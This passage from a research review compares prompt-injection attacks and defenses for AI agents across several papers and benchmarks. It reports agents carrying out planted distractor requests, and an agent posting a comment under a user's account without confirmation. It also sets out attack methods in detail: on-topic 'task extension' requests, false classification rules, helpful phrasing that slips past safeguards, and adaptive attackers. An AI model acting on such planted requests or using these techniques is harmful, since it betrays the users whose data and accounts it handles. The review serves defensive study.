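The last two columns give a better-controlled comparison because they use the same datasets and differ only in training targets. Near targets cut attack success from 24% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 27% to 7% on Qasper and from 21.5% to zero on InjecAgent. I think this is the strongest evidence in the paper that the choice of attack examples matters. Oddly, the 21.5% is worse than Meta-SecAlign's own 13.5%. The rest of the LocalAlign procedure seems to have done some harm on InjecAgent, though the near targets more than made up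 for it.

It is less clear that near targets work because they are close. Gong and colleagues also removed, one at a time, the rules the generator follows when writing the new commands. Without the rule that a command must belong to the same kind of task, attack success rose from 8% to 27% on HotpotQA and from 7% to 28% on Qasper, as their account predicts. On InjecAgent, the one dataset that involves tool calls, it rose only from zero to 0.4%, so the defense worked nearly as well there when the generator could use other kinds of task. Removing a rule against references to the generator's own prompt raised attack success on HotpotQA to 21%, though that rule has little to do with closeness. All the HotpotQA and Qasper figures are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 cases each, so some of these differences may be noise.

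The defenses rank similarly on a second model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, but Meta-SecAlign's weak point is different. With Meta-SecAlign, attacks succeeded 43.5% of the time on InjecAgent and 4.0% on Qasper, where the undefended rate was only 11%. LocalAlign reduced these rates to 4.6% and 2.0%. Document questions were a weak point for Llama but not for Qwen, so weakness against injections close to the original task can't fully describe the effect of Meta-SecAlign's training.

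#### What this says about extensions

LocalAlign's training targets are wrong answers in text, and none pairs a correct answer with an unauthorized action. InjecAgent does test unauthorized tool calls, and the drop to zero there is encouraging because it suggests that training on wrong answers can carry over to actions. But an unauthorized call may be unrelated to the user's task. An experiment on extensions would compare the outside copy with the deleted file before and after training, and the paper's results don't separate the two.

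It is also possible that LocalAlign's models have simply become better at ignoring every command in the data field. In their training, it is wrong to follow any such command, even one that suits the task. Chen and colleagues state the same assumption for Meta-SecAlign, which treats outside content as data that contains no further instructions. A model that has learned this rule thoroughly will refuse both the outside copy and the user's recipe.

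The utility tests can't settle this because they include no agent tasks and no documents whose instructions the user wants carried out. They cover general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. LocalAlign scored at most 2 percentage points below Meta-SecAlign on any of them, but the losses were larger relative to the undefended models. Llama's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, and Qwen's on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Most of each drop was already present with Meta-SecAlign.

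Training a model to ignore injected commands gives little protection against planted false facts. Gong and colleagues tested three question-answering datasets with corrupted evidence, which need not contain any command. On average, the attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time without a defense, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign. They consider this a separate problem that LocalAlign isn't meant to solve, though the distinction will matter little to a user whose summary understates an invoice total.

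Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker adapts to the defense. Gong and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model. Across HotpotQA and Qasper, the attacks succeeded 65.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 25.5% of the time against LocalAlign.

### RETA: reasoning from the user's task

LocalAlign makes the attack examples harder but gives the model no explicit way to tell an authorized action from an unauthorized one. He et al. try to provide one with RETA (reasoning-enabled task alignment). Before each set of tool calls, the agent identifies in writing anything in the latest tool result that tries to redirect it away from the user's task, and explains why the planned calls follow from that task alone. A separate model scores this reasoning during training.

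The first part is again worded to catch hijacking. A request to send a copy of the summary to an outside recipient doesn't lead the agent away from summarizing, so the agent could honestly report that it had seen no attempt to redirect it. The second part should stop the agent from sending the copy.

Training has two stages. In the first, an attacking model learns to write injections that work against the undefended agent. Left alone, it tends to find a successful formula and repeat it. In a pilot, He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 agent on attacks produced this way, and the success rate of one attack family excluded from training rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. They therefore gave the attacker an extra reward for novelty. A language model describes the strategy behind each injection, and the system compares that description with a dictionary of 32 recurring strategies. The reward is larger when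 the dictionary explains less of the description.

In the second stage, the agent trains on the successful attacks. It gets separate rewards for leaving the attacker's task undone, completing the user's task, and reasoning well. The attacks vary in how the attacker presents a goal, but nothing in the rewards encourages goals closer to the user's request.

He and colleagues tested RETA on 40 *AgentDojo* cases for each of two models, using six attacks that revise their injections after observing the agent's behavior. On the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, attacks succeeded on average 2.92% of the time against RETA, 12.5% against Meta-SecAlign, and 32.1% with no defense. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 3.75%, 5.00%, and 14.2%. Six attacks on 40 cases make 240 trials per model, so RETA allowed 7 successes on Qwen3 and Meta-SecAlign allowed 30. On Llama, the counts were nearly the same, at 9 and 12.

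The written check seems to help. In a simpler experiment on Qwen, fixed attacks from unfamiliar families succeeded 19.6% of the time against agents that imitated safe examples without reasoning, and 4.2% of the time when the examples included reasoning. Reasoning also reduced the success rate of one of the adaptive attacks from 40.0% to 27.5%.

RETA reduced completion of clean tasks only slightly, from 61.9% to 60.8% on Qwen and from 48.5% to 45.4% on Llama. Under adaptive attack, the Qwen agent with RETA completed the user's task 55.8% of the time, close to the undefended agent's 57.5% but well below Meta-SecAlign's 69.2%. The reasoning also slowed the Qwen agent, which used about 34,000 tokens per run on clean office tasks instead of 18,000 and took 11.3 seconds instead of 4.4.

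In some of the remaining failures, the agent wrote that the planted request was untrustworthy and then made the tool call anyway. In others, it was too strict and rejected information from a tool result that the user's task required. The rent task poses the same difficulty as the invoice total. The new rent appears only in the landlord's notice, so an agent that rejects that amount cannot complete the task.

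#### Were any of the attacks on-topic?

He and colleagues do not sort their attacks by topic or report a separate success rate for on-topic ones. Their example goals include transferring ten dollars, forwarding an earnings report, deleting a file and sending somebody a link. Another example is closer to on-topic. During a banking task, an attacker plants text in a transaction to make the agent change who receives a recurring payment. The example doesn't include the user's request, so we can't tell whether the attack is on-topic.

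The choice of test cases favors injections that leave the user's task intact. He and colleagues first selected cases in which the undefended agent completed both tasks, and added others only when those ran out. They also built the agent's first training examples from runs in which both tasks succeeded. This improves on training that always contrasts one complete answer with another. But an unrelated transfer can also leave the user's task intact, as the deleted file does in the invoice example. There is more reason to expect RETA to work on extensions than the other methods, because its check refers to the user's task, but the 2.92% and 3.75% figures don't measure whether it does.

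These figures also cannot be compared with LocalAlign's. All three teams report attack success rates against Meta-SecAlign on InjecAgent with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Gong and colleagues report 43.5%, compared with 76.0% without a defense. He and colleagues report 4.2%, compared with 55.4%, and Chen and colleagues report 1.7%, compared with 3.3%. The undefended rates vary so much that the tests themselves must differ substantially. Comparisons within a paper are reasonably safe, but a ranking across papers would be meaningless.

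### Models from large developers

The models in these experiments are small by current standards, mostly between 4 and 8 billion parameters. Large developers train much stronger models, and their training may not have the same gaps. The blanket assumption behind OpenAI's 2024 instruction-hierarchy data would cover extensions as well as hijackings. The set rule in the 2026 *IH-Challenge* paper would not, but developers using it could still include on-topic additions in their training examples.

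Test scores are only indirect evidence of what models learn from training. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, on the same benchmarks as their own 70-billion-parameter model, Meta-SecAlign. On *AgentDojo*, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against GPT-5 and 2.3% against Gemini. SEP is a set of about 9,100 text tasks that each contain a different planted request, and an attack counted as successful if any of its six versions worked. On SEP, attacks succeeded in 52.6% of cases against GPT-5, 74.6% against Gemini, and 4.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The commercial services may include defenses outside the model, so this comparison is weak evidence about training methods.

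Still, topic alone doesn't easily explain the contrast between the two benchmarks. The same systems almost never made an attacker's tool call, but often carried out a planted request when it only affected the text of an answer. They may have learned to be careful about consequential actions in particular, or about the kinds of attack that agent benchmarks contain. Either kind of caution would help more against an injection that sends a copy outside, which looks like a leak, than against one that adds a sentence to the summary or alters a figure in it.

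More recent work by developers focuses on attackers that adapt. Chen and colleagues cite GPT-Red, a 2026 system that automates attacks through self-play, and Anthropic's work on Claude Opus 5 as proprietary efforts against stronger injections. Progress against these attacks might carry over to injections whose goals are closer to the user's task. A result from LocalAlign faintly hints at a connection. Training on near answers reduced the success rate of computer-optimized attacks on AlpacaFarm from 2.40% to 0.48%, though with 208 test cases that is a drop from five successes to one.

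## Controlled experiments on how closely an injected request fits the task

None of the training experiments compared on-topic and off-topic requests under otherwise equal conditions. A clean comparison would vary how well the planted request fits the user's task without changing its wording, its position in what the agent reads, or the harm it would do. This is hard because all three tend to change with fit. If the user wants a report summarized, a planted request to forward the report fits the task better than one to delete a mailbox, but it also looks less destructive.

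### The Task Alignment Benchmark

The Task Alignment Benchmark (TAB), from *No More, No Less* (Mavali, Pape and colleagues, 2026), comes fairly close to a clean comparison. It tests terminal agents, which work by typing commands on a command line. TAB builds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks such as repairing a code repository or recovering a database. Each task runs in its own isolated system, and a program checks whether the system ends up in the right state.

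They cut details from each user instruction until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer solve the task from the instruction alone. They put the missing details, the "cue", in a file or command output that agents usually come across while working. Next to the cue they placed a "distractor", a request for something the user doesn't need. An agent that obeys everything it reads in files and command output will also carry out the distractor, while one that ignores it all will fail the task.

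In one task, the user wants lost database records recovered. The cue is that a log file is corrupted and there should be 11 records. The distractor is a request to save the operating system's kernel version in a hidden file. GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all used the cue. Opus 4.7 did not follow the distractor because it hadn't come from the user. GPT-5.5 treated it as a further requirement, and Gemini called it a secondary task and did it first.

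Four researchers independently reviewed every task, and 60 of the 89 needed at least one revision. Mavali and colleagues excluded six tasks that Opus 4.7 could still solve without the cue.

The score has two parts. Cue utilization, U, is the probability that an agent solves the altered task, given that it can solve the original version and has seen the cue. Distraction resistance, R, is one minus the probability that the agent carries out the distractor after seeing it. Task alignment is their product:

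T = U × R

For GPT-5.5, that is 0.85 × 0.27, or 23%, and for Opus 4.7 it is 0.77 × 0.94, or 72%. The two models are almost equally good at the original tasks, so the difference comes mainly from the extra requests. The table shows these two models and three of the other eight.

| Model | Original tasks solved | U | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
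| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51% | 66% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models than these, but the spread still shows that an agent's skill at the task doesn't predict whether it will act on an unneeded request.

Mavali and colleagues also report the share of runs in which the agent got both things right, which can differ from T because T multiplies two averages. This share equals T for Opus 4.7 but is lower for the other nine models, for example 16% for GPT-5.5. An agent that treats one line in a file as suspect may treat the adjacent line the same way, so runs that resist the distractor would miss the cue more often. The two figures also cover somewhat different tasks, because the joint share excludes tasks the agent couldn't solve in their original form.

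Across all ten models, agents carried out the extra request in 1,331 of the 2,250 runs that contained it (59%). Mavali and colleagues had a language model classify one run per model and task. Its classification of whether the agent had carried out the extra request matched the files left behind in 95.3% of the runs they checked. The main failure was that agents used the cue, finished the user's task and also carried out the extra request. Few agents lost track of what the user wanted, so a detector that looks for the agent abandoning its task would have had little to detect.

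### When the same request sounds more relevant

Mavali and colleagues also varied how relevant the distractor sounded. In one task, about recovering lost edits to a personal website, every version of the distractor asks for a list of installed software packages in a named file. The "blind" version justifies this with a general policy. The "informed" version mentions troubleshooting a web application, which suits the files the agent is working in. The "targeted" version mentions restoring the missing edits, which is what the user asked for.

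The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of blind distractors (requests that made no reference to the task), 68% of informed ones and 50% of targeted ones (requests that seemed to serve the task). Qwen-3.6-35B, the only other model in this experiment, showed the same trend, although its resistance fell only from about 57% for informed distractors to 52% for targeted ones.

In all three versions, the request appeared in the same place and asked for the same file, so its position and harm stayed the same. Its true relation to the task also stayed the same, because a package list doesn't bring back lost edits, whatever the stated reason for requesting it. By the definitions used for the invoice, all three requests are off-topic, even if they sound on-topic. The experiment therefore shows the effect of apparent relevance, and a request that really concerned the lost edits might do better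 or worse.

Making the request sound relevant required rewording it, but the rewording also changed other features of the text. In the website example, the blind version states a requirement and warns of a consequence, while the targeted version asks politely and explains what to do if the step fails. Some of the difference in results could come from the tone or the more complete instructions.

A second experiment removed the cue beside the distractor without changing the distractor's text. Agents carried out the distractor 9 to 19 percentage points more often when the cue was there. With informed distractors, for instance, Qwen's resistance was 76% without the cue and 57% with it. Wording can't explain this difference, so useful information nearby seems to make an unrelated request more credible. But removing the cue also takes away information the agent needs to solve the task, and an agent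 that is stuck may behave differently for that reason alone.

Where the text appeared mattered less. Agents carried out 66% of the distractors they saw in command output, 53% of those in code comments and 73% of those in data files. The rate was only 11% for images, video and other binary files, probably because models can't reliably read text in those formats.

All of these experiments used agents without a defense, so they can't show whether a defense widens the gap between close and distant requests. They do show that the gap can exist without a defense, at least in two open-weight models. It isn't inevitable, though, since Opus 4.7's 94% resistance was measured on targeted distractors, TAB's default.

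The distractors are also harmless requests for log entries, lists of files, registrations and similar housekeeping. An agent that writes an unnecessary file might still refuse to email a summary to a stranger, and Mavali and colleagues leave explicitly adversarial requests for later work.

### Six defenses on the same tasks

Because every TAB task depends on information in the same place as an unwanted request, the benchmark exposes a defense that simply discards instructions. Mavali and colleagues tried six defenses on three of the models:

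- Spotlighting puts markers around tool output and tells the agent to treat everything between them as data.
- RUP repeats the user's request after each tool result, with a reminder to ignore other instructions.
- SIC has a model rewrite every tool result to remove instructions.
- PromptArmor does this only when a detector flags the result.
- Firewall has a model remove injected requests unrelated to the user's task.
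- Task Shield has a model judge whether each instruction contributes to the user's task.

The results below are for GPT-5.4 mini, with a single run of each defense.

| Defense | Extra request carried out | Task solved | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 36% | 15% |
| SIC | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| PromptArmor | 43% | 28% | 27% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 34% | 37% |
| RUP | 15% | 30% | 51% |
| Firewall | 18% | 24% | 32% |
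| Task Shield | 7% | 33% | 53% |

SIC applies a broad rule against instructions in outside data, which lowers task success when a task depends on them. It almost eliminated the extra actions by removing the distractor, but it also removed the cue, and task success fell from 0.36 to 0.01. Of the other two models, SIC did less damage to MiniMax, which still solved 10% of the tasks, while Qwen solved under 3%.

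Mavali and colleagues conclude that current defenses largely fail to improve task alignment. That seems too harsh for GPT-5.4 mini, where five of the six defenses raised T and two more than tripled it. Results for the other models are less favorable. Spotlighting and RUP raised MiniMax's T from 33% to about 41%, a gain not much larger than the variation between runs, and no defense improved Qwen's T.

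Task Shield did well only on GPT-5.4 mini. T fell from 33% to 4% on MiniMax and from 37% to zero on Qwen. Mavali and colleagues suggest that this is because the defended model also acts as the judge, so the defense depends on how well that model judges relevance. But the planted text appeared in only about 6% of the MiniMax and Qwen runs, compared with more than 80% without a defense, so most of these agents never reached the passage that the judge was supposed to assess. The defense apparently disrupted their work much earlier, so the low scores are weak evidence about judgments of relevance. Firewall had the same problem on both models.

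Task Shield's good result also warrants some caution. Its developers released no code, so Mavali and colleagues reconstructed its prompts from the published description. Their version instructs the judge to give no credit for logging, audits, registration or collecting system information that the user didn't request. This is nearly a list of TAB's distractors, and a judge without such hints might catch fewer of them.

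The largest gap in this test, for comparing hijacking with extension, is that it includes no hijackings. Firewall's developers reported almost no successful attacks on *AgentDojo* and two other benchmarks, whereas GPT-5.4 mini with Firewall carried out the extra request in 18% of TAB runs. A filter instructed to remove unrelated requests would produce this pattern if it let through those that sounded related. But the models and tasks differ between the tests, and a filter that lets a harmless request through might still stop a theft.

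### Distance between the task and the requested action

TAB varies the justification for a request while keeping the request fixed. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, suggests that an injection is more likely to work when the requested action itself is semantically close to what the agent is already doing.

Rashidi's experiments, which were designed to answer other questions, used 20 office scenarios, each with a sequence of three tools that could complete the user's request. Rashidi planted the injected text in the result of a chosen tool call. With GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, injections succeeded in 12 of 20 runs when the text was in the first result, 4 in the second, 2 in the third, and none in later results. Much of this decline occurred because the agent finished before it reached the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 never carried out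 an injected request, but in 9 of its 20 runs with the text in the first result, it called no tools and so never read the text.

The idea about distance came from looking at which scenarios had succeeded. Five scenarios never succeeded at any position in the main experiment. In one of them, the user wants to send the team a thank-you email, and the planted request is to send a hidden copy to an outsider. Rashidi contrasts this with a scenario in which the user wants a financial report summarized, and the planted request is to send the data to an outside address presented as a regulator's. That injection worked when placed in either the first or the second tool result. This request is almost the same as the one for an outside copy in the invoice example.

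Rashidi proposes a mechanism that would explain such a difference. An agent may not follow an injection either because it recognizes the request as illegitimate or because the request is irrelevant to its task. Rashidi calls the second case incidental bypass. This protection would weaken as the request got closer to the task, even if the agent's ability to recognize attacks stayed the same. The experiments can't distinguish the two cases, since the record of both is the same: the agent read the text and didn't act on it.

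Rashidi is open about the main limitation, which is that the scenarios don't control for distance. The difference could have several other causes:

- The requests that never succeeded often involved deletion, secret copying or other serious actions. Rashidi also credits safety training for the agent's caution about these, so harm and distance change together.
- In two of the five scenarios, GPT-4o-mini usually answered without calling a tool in the first-position runs. It can't have rejected a request it never saw.
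- Some successful scenarios required the agent to open a file before it could answer, which made planted text in the second result easier to reach.

The classification is also debatable. Adding a hidden recipient to the thank-you email was classed as distant, but it changes a detail in an email the user wanted sent, which many people would call close to the task. In another scenario classed as distant, the user wants old email drafts deleted and the attacker wants an executive's emails deleted, which is much the same action on different messages. Since the judgments of distance came after the results, they may partly reflect which attacks had failed.

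The paper's own counts contradict Rashidi's further claim that the five scenarios resisted every wording tried. Those five include two of the four deletion scenarios, but two of the wordings succeeded in three of the four. At least one of the five therefore did not resist every wording, so the set is less stable than the explanation requires.

*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) tested the web agent Agent-E with malicious additions to its plan, varying how closely they fit the user's task. The attacks corrupt the plan in the agent's memory, which gives the attacker more access than a prompt injection in a web page would. In tasks involving private data, additions unrelated to the user's task never succeeded, while additions that linked the task to the attacker's goal succeeded 53.3% of the time.

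The same paper compares direct insertions with ones that match the user's task. Matching the task raised the success rate from 70.7% to 94.7% on tasks that ask for an opinion, and from zero to 18.7% on factual tasks. But how much room the task leaves for judgment had a larger effect, since direct insertions on opinion tasks still succeeded far more often than matched ones on factual tasks. The paper's claim that semantic alignment is the key to success therefore needs a qualification.

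*Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives matched examples in which an agent rejects an open attempt to replace its task but carries out the same command when it looks like a minor step in the workflow. The paper cautions that these examples don't show how often this happens.

### Phrasing the request as help

The "task-aligned" injections in *Mind the Web* had some of the highest success rates in this literature. Shapira and colleagues built a travel website with a comment section, planted text there as ordinary comments or inside images, and gave web agents harmless jobs such as summarizing the page. They demonstrated attacks on four agents, including OpenAI's Operator, and defined nine types of attack, from stopping the task early to stealing passwords.

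The success rates come from one agent, Browser Use, run with different underlying models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that stopped the agent from working or sent it to another site succeeded 90 to 100% of the time, and those that stole a file or posted on social media succeeded 80 to 100% of the time. Some of the harder attacks needed slight rewording for a particular model, so these rates apply to an attacker who can revise the text.

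These numbers show that the agents were very vulnerable, but not that the helpful phrasing was the reason, because Shapira and colleagues didn't test the same requests phrased as plain commands. If plain commands had also succeeded 90% of the time, the phrasing would have added nothing.

Rashidi's experiment makes that comparison on a small scale, varying the wording while keeping the scenario and requested action fixed. GPT-4o-mini carried out 5 of 20 requests worded as a plain note and 11 of 20 presented as a way to give the user a more complete response, which fits Shapira and colleagues' account. But wording that claimed authority and overrode earlier instructions succeeded in 12 of 20 runs, and assigning the agent a new role succeeded in 15 of 20. Overt takeovers therefore worked at least as well as an offer of help against this undefended model. With only 20 runs for each wording, chance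 could account for much of the variation.

The phrasing may matter more when a defense is present. Shapira and colleagues noticed that Operator, which OpenAI had trained against injections, was less likely to display a warning or ask for confirmation when planted text recommended something than when it gave an order. They suggest that its safeguards respond to the language of commands, a crude sign that a defense might learn from examples of hijacking. They give no counts, so readers cannot judge how large the effect was.

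How the user delegated the task also mattered. Operator usually asked before posting a comment on a website, but when the user told it to handle the summary "end-to-end" while they got coffee, it posted an embarrassing comment under the user's account without asking. A broad instruction leaves more actions that could plausibly belong to the task, and here the planted request was one of them. A narrower instruction made the same result much harder to obtain.

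Shapira and colleagues expect confirmation prompts to have a similar weakness. Turning on a camera is obviously sensitive, so an agent is likely to ask first. Moving to another website because of a notice that the current page is out of date may look sensible, so the agent may not ask. Harm and fit are again hard to separate, because actions that blend into a task often look minor.

### Changing the grounds of a decision

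An attacker can also leave the user's task unchanged but alter the standard the model uses to carry it out. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Reasoning Hijacking*, studied this with models that had to identify spam emails, toxic comments and negative film reviews. The planted text gives the model a false rule for classifying them. If it claims that only emails with active links count as spam, a spam email without links will pass. The model still classifies the email, as the user asked, but gets the answer wrong.

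This changes a detail and does not extend the task, because it involves no tool call or extra step. Changing a detail also generally makes success harder to measure, because a response can complete the task and still be wrong. *On Task, Off Track*, by Gong and colleagues, uses one automated judge to decide whether a response completes a task, regardless of whether it is correct. A second judge compares the response with another output for the same task and checks separately whether the two agree in scope, decision and essential content. Classification avoids this difficulty because the right label is known.

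Liu and colleagues compared false rules with six attacks designed to take over the model's output. They counted an attack as successful if it reversed a label that the model had previously got right. All of these attacks target a wrong label for the same item, and the planted text always comes after the item. The harm and position are therefore about the same, but the attacks differ in how the text is meant to produce the wrong label.

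The comparison gives some direct evidence that a defense widens the gap. On film reviews, one short takeover attack succeeded 100% of the time against the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. When the user's prompt warned that the data might contain malicious instructions, the rate fell to 1.6%. The false rules succeeded 93.9% of the time without the warning and 94.4% with it.

The two attacks also differ in length and content. The false-rule text has about 200 tokens, compared with 29 for the takeover, and includes made-up reasoning that applies the rule and states the wrong label. Stating the label fits poorly with Liu and colleagues' definition, which excludes text that directly commands a label. Much of the attack's success depends on the reasoning, since leaving it out reduced the success rate on film reviews to 58.2%. But the warning lowered that rate only slightly, to 55.3%, although this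 shorter version has only about 55 tokens. For another takeover attack of about 49 tokens, the warning lowered the rate from 55.3% to 30.1%. So length is probably not the whole explanation.

A longer takeover attack changes the subject gradually over about 400 tokens. It succeeded every time against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, whichever of three warnings or reminders the prompt contained. So an attack can evade a defense because it doesn't look abrupt, even when it replaces the task.

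Liu and colleagues also tested models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. The table compares the false rules with the most successful takeover attack in each case.

| Task | StruQ, false rule | StruQ, best takeover | SecAlign, false rule | SecAlign, best takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 47.3% | 18.1% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| Negative reviews | 56.1% | 11.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 84.8% |

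False rules did clearly better against StruQ on all three tasks. Against SecAlign, they did better on reviews, about the same on toxic comments and much worse on spam, where the gradual takeover was again the most successful. Liu and colleagues state that the attacks can bypass both defenses, which might suggest stronger results than these. The SecAlign figures for toxic comments and reviews are low enough that the training may have helped a good deal, but there are no results for the same models before training to compare them with.

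Liu and colleagues added further requirements to the spam prompt, such as answering in a particular format, to check that the model was still doing the user's task. Gemma met the format requirement 100% of the time without an attack, 98% under the false-rule attack, and at most 49% under the takeover attacks. Under the false-rule attack, the model kept following its legitimate instructions while reaching the wrong decision, so a check for whether it was still on task would probably have missed the attack.

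The model's internal state still differed between clean and attacked inputs. Liu and colleagues measured how much attention the model paid to the original instruction while processing the input. Clean inputs scored highest, takeover attacks scored lowest, and false rules fell in between, though the scores still separated them from clean inputs. This suggests that the signal weakens but doesn't disappear as an attack leaves more of the task in place. The experiment didn't test false rules written without instruction formatting or invented reasoning, which might produce a smaller shift.

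The difference between commands and claims could also explain these results, with closeness to the task playing little part. The warnings tell the model to watch for commands, while a false rule is largely a claim about how to classify an email. A defense could miss the rule for the same reason it would miss a forged statement that a department head has approved a refund.

### Separating fit from everything else

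TAB's relevance experiment controls harm and position best, because the agent faces the same harmless request in the same place each time. Its cue experiment also keeps the wording fixed. Neither experiment changes whether the requested action really concerns the user's task. Rashidi's scenarios differ in this, but also in harm and in how often the agent reads the planted text. *Reasoning Hijacking* keeps the outcome and position about the same but changes the injection from a command to a rule. *Mind the Web* has no comparison group.

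With those limits, most of the results suggest that models are more likely to act on planted text when it seems to belong to their task. LocalAlign also finds a weak correlation in this direction between an answer's closeness to the correct one and its likelihood. However, most of the evidence comes from undefended agents. Only *Reasoning Hijacking* measures both near and overt attacks with and without a defense, and its task is labeling text, where the agent has no opportunity to take an unauthorized action.

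A better test could keep the planted text identical and change the user's request. For example, the same invoice could contain a request to send a copy to an outside address. One user asks the agent to summarize the invoice and email it to a colleague, while another asks it to read the invoice and add the due date to a calendar. Sending the copy is unauthorized and equally harmful in both cases, but it is much closer to the first task. Running both cases with and without a defense would show whether the defense widens the gap in how often the injection succeeds. The paired emails that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used are similar, but they vary whether the user authorized the action, not how close it is to the task.

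## What injection benchmarks test and leave out

Most experiments on closeness used small sets of purpose-built cases. Developers of defenses usually report an attack success rate on a standard benchmark instead. A low rate is evidence of a useful defense against task extensions only if the benchmark includes them and the defended agent can still do its work.

### How AgentDojo pairs tasks and attacks

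*AgentDojo* has 97 user tasks across its four simulated settings. Its developers wrote the attackers' goals separately, then paired every goal with every user task in the same setting. The original 2024 release had 629 pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949, which *SecOPD* breaks down into 560 for office work, 144 for banking, 140 for travel and 105 for workplace chat.

The benchmark described in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) inserts the planted text where outside data would naturally appear, such as in an email or a file. After the run, a program inspects the simulated accounts to see whether, for instance, the agent sent an email or transferred money. This works well for detecting added actions, but detecting a false total in a summary takes a different kind of check because the error doesn't change the accounts.

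Each injected goal has to work alongside every task in its setting, so its author can't tailor it to any one task, and it will be on-topic only by chance. SecAlign's random pairing had the same effect on training data, so a model could train on mostly off-topic injections and then score well on a test made up mostly of the same kind. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which tests a defense on 130 *AgentDojo* pairs, describes every injected goal as a tool call unrelated to the user's task.

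*AgentDojo* tests more than hijacking, though. Chang and colleagues labeled its pairs, and under their rules the benchmark's built-in attack, which several later studies use as their standard, is task-preserving because it tells the agent to do the attacker's job first rather than abandon the user's. The typical *AgentDojo* attack therefore resembles the file deletion in the invoice example, an unrelated action alongside the user's task.

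A defense that reacted only when the agent abandoned its task would do badly on *AgentDojo*. Good scores suggest that defenses use some other cue, such as the unrelated subject, the harm, or the wording of the built-in attack. These scores are much weaker evidence that a defense would catch an injected request to send a copy to an outsider, because that request shares the task's subject.

Some pairs are on-topic by chance, and Chang and colleagues note that the topic and added-action labels vary considerably within the benchmark. The boundary is also hard to apply consistently. They had four OpenAI models label 1,049 cases from three benchmarks and compared the results with human labels. GPT-5.4 mini generally did worse than the other three at judging topic and whether the attack preserves the user's task, particularly in banking.

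### Low scores with other causes

An attack success rate can also be low because the agent is unable to do the tasks, rather than because it recognizes attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) left out the office suite because the agents it tested completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of that suite's cases. The suite makes up 59% of the 949 pairs, so it can lower a weak agent's overall attack success rate.

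An attack may also fail because the agent is reluctant to act. *Render Before Reading* reports no successful attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 under the default prompt, but in the logs the model often put off payments because it lacked details. The experiments therefore used a prompt stating that the model had enough information to act.

The third possibility is that the model was trained on the test's attacks. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) think newer models have probably trained on widely used attack templates, such as the one built into *AgentDojo*, so they chose older models for their main comparison. A model could learn to reject that template without getting better at judging whether an email to an outside address is authorized.

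### An audit of nine benchmarks

Chang and colleagues applied their nine dimensions to *AgentDojo* and eight other benchmarks. Most of the attacks are visible to the user, in plain language, contained in a single piece of text and not conditional on anything. How an attack relates to the user's task depends on the benchmark:

- Sleeper Memory, which tests attacks on an agent's long-term memory, uses goals unrelated to the user's request.
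- Trojan Hippo plants instructions that stay dormant until a related request arrives. Chang and colleagues label the session in which the agent first reads them off-topic, and every attack eventually adds a tool call.
- WASP and StepJack test agents that operate a graphical interface. Their actions are generic clicks and keystrokes, so the annotators could not separate added actions from changed details.
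- AgentPI is the benchmark they selected for its on-topic attacks and changed details, which the others contain less often.

A benchmark can contain many cases but few attacker goals. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 distinct attack texts from a public competition, but four scenarios determine what the attacker wants, so Chang and colleagues annotated the scenarios.

They also checked which labels occur together. Nine dimensions with two labels each give 144 possible pairs, and 19 of them (13%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Fifteen of those 19 combine two of the less common labels, such as on-topic, changed detail and task-preserving, although only 36 of the 144 possible pairs do.

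The 13% figure understates the gap, because a pair counts as covered if it appears in any benchmark, however rarely. It also doesn't measure coverage of task extension, which combines three labels: on-topic, added action and task-preserving. The benchmarks could include every pair of these labels without including all three together. Two of the six publicly documented attacks that Chang and colleagues classify have all three.

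A benchmark can also cover many attacks without specifying how relevant each one is to the user's task. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as terminal agents on 40 long tasks, with 56 attacks such as stealing login keys, creating administrator accounts and disabling safeguards. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, as judged by a language model. Each attack is defined by its wording, the places it can appear, its position there and a test for success, but not by its relevance to the user's task, so the average can't be split into on-topic and off-topic attacks.

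It does, however, report one result about defenses. On a subset of cases with high attack success, stricter prompt instructions reduced the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, whereas safety classifiers designed for chat left it at about 44%. A filter can therefore miss many attacks even when they aren't designed to resemble the task.

### Forty rewritten cases

To see whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took all 40 user tasks in *AgentDojo*'s office suite and paired each with one randomly chosen attack. A language model then rewrote each case to be on-topic, to change only a detail, and to take effect only under a stated condition. They ran the original and rewritten cases on GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model.

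None of the original attacks succeeded, with or without a defense, but 7 of the 40 rewritten ones succeeded without a defense. In the same experiment on two older models, successes rose from 2 to 10 on Llama 3.3 70B and from 0 to 18 on GPT-4o mini.

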